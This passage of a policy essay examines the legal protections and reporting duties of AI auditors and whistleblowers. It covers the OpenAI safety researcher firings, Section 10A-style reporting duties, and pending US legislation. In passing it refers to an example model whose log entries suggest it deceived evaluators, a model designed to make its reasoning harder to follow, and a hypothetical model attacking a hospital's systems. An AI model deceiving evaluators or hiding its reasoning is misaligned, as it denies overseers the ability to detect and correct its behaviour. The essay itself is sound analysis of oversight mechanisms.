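In the United States, the evaluator loses nearly all of this protection by going to a newspaper. The trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials or lawyers and in sealed court filings, and the company could seek damages and a court order to stop further disclosures. The EU directive protects a person who goes public after reporting the breach to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They need not wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

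An auditor with the right to describe its working conditions could, without breaking its confidentiality agreement, announce that it had stopped work because of an unresolved disagreement about a serious risk. If it did not describe the model, readers would learn very little, and some might imagine something worse than the truth. But a regulator could then issue a subpoena, which confidentiality agreements usually allow an auditor to answer. California's attorney general has already issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

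Other professions have had to decide when a danger justifies breaking a confidence outright. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The evaluator in the example would not meet that test, because the evidence is four log entries with a disputed explanation and the harm depends on how the next model turns out. An evaluator who knew that a model was attacking a hospital's computers, and that the company had decided to leave it running, would probably meet it.

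Few findings in AI auditing are as clear as the hospital case, and much of METR's November evidence from Anthropic was ambiguous. An auditor who breaks an agreement over ambiguous evidence and turns out to be wrong will make it harder for every auditor to get access. That is a good reason to go to a regulator before the public, if there is a regulator able to act.

### The OpenAI researchers and the engineer's risk

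The engineer who told the evaluator about the problem has even less legal protection for that conversation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. An embedded evaluator may work alongside the company's staff but is still legally an outsider. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

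His comment was about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026. OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article in September about Astra, a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in the chats with Greenblatt, who was then at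 Redwood Research. OpenAI had invited Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns and agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks, since police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

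The researchers dispute this account and describe different reasons for their dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and ABC News reports that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the company cited her opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. All three deny leaking their concerns about Astra to The Information.

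On 8 October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's safety bodies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the recipients included the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's findings. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors narrower access.

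OpenAI did not end that work, since it announced METR's pilot five weeks later. The dispute with Apollo over scope fits the researchers' second fear, but nobody has shown that the firings were related to it.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, and Koch also co-wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali. The argument depends on the firings being about sharing information with evaluators, but OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune, and Wang's account of her own dismissal doesn't concern evaluators.

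The public still doesn't know what information the researchers shared or whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be a real secret or exactly what an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in needed. The disappearing messages don't settle the question, because someone leaking secrets would want them but many people use them out of habit. The deleted messages may also have contained evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

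Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, the letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An embedded evaluator would have wanted to hear that warning, but Bullock's account of the law suggests that the two employees could have lost their jobs for passing it on.

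OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both disputes were about what an employee could tell an outsider. An auditor's confidentiality agreement can't settle that question, because it binds only the auditor. The company would also have to tell its employees in writing which subjects they may discuss with auditors, and promise not to punish them for honest answers within those limits.

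The pilots' list of pre-approved contacts gives some protection to employees who discuss only the approved subjects. But after October, an engineer with something awkward to report might prefer not to be on the list.

### The duty on financial auditors

Accountants who audit listed American companies do not have to choose between their contract and their conscience in the same way. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells them when they must report to the regulator:

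1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act works out whether it probably happened and how it might affect the company's accounts.
2. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
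4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. Resigning does not remove this duty.

The company gets several chances to fix the problem and report it before the auditor does. Nobody can privately sue the auditing firm over its report's conclusions, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send a report. The company has little reason to blame the auditor personally, since the auditor had no choice.

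Auditors rarely reach the last step. The SEC received only about 30 such reports in the law's first seven years, a period that included Enron's collapse. Companies may have fixed most problems once an auditor threatened to report them, or auditors may have avoided concluding that an act was illegal. AI auditors under a similar duty could be just as reluctant to reach that conclusion, especially if they wanted to be invited back.

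### What an equivalent for AI auditors would need

Under Section 10A, an illegal act triggers the auditor's duty to report. That trigger would work poorly for AI because few dangerous things are illegal. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents would be a better trigger, and it already covers the model in the example. The duty to report could also apply when a company crosses a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the safeguards it promised. A vaguer trigger, such as any serious disagreement about risk, would produce many reports that nobody could assess and make company staff more guarded with auditors.

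Even a precise trigger requires judgement, since the evaluator and the safety lead disagree about whether the model deceived anyone. A rule could require two senior auditors to agree before a report went out, and the report could include the company's explanation. The company might have five working days to investigate the four log entries, and might have to stop using the model for training in the meantime. If it did neither, it would have one day to notify the regulator before the auditor did.

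The report would also need to go to someone who could understand it and act on it. In the United States, no single body clearly does both. CAISI has tested dozens of models but relies on voluntary agreements and can't order a company to stop using one. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 but has no comparable technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but these powers might again not cover the internal model in the example.

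Legal protection for reporting a problem would have to cover the auditing organisation as well as its staff, and contract claims as well as trade secret claims. It should also stop a company from ending an audit because of a report, at least until the regulator has looked into the report. Engineers who answer an auditor's questions would need similar protection, or auditors would learn of fewer problems to report.

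Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues say this version extends them to contractors. That could be a large improvement for evaluators, although it's uncertain whether "contractor" would include the staff of an organisation like Transluce, which took no fee from OpenAI. The amendment also wouldn't require anyone to report, so an evaluator who feared losing access could still keep quiet.

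Its prospects are hard to judge. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes binding AI safeguards as stalled in Congress after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A separate Senate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, appeared on the House's schedule for 30 November, according to Newsroom America. Earlier versions of that bill dealt with people working on federal contracts, so it would probably not help an evaluator whom an AI company invited privately.
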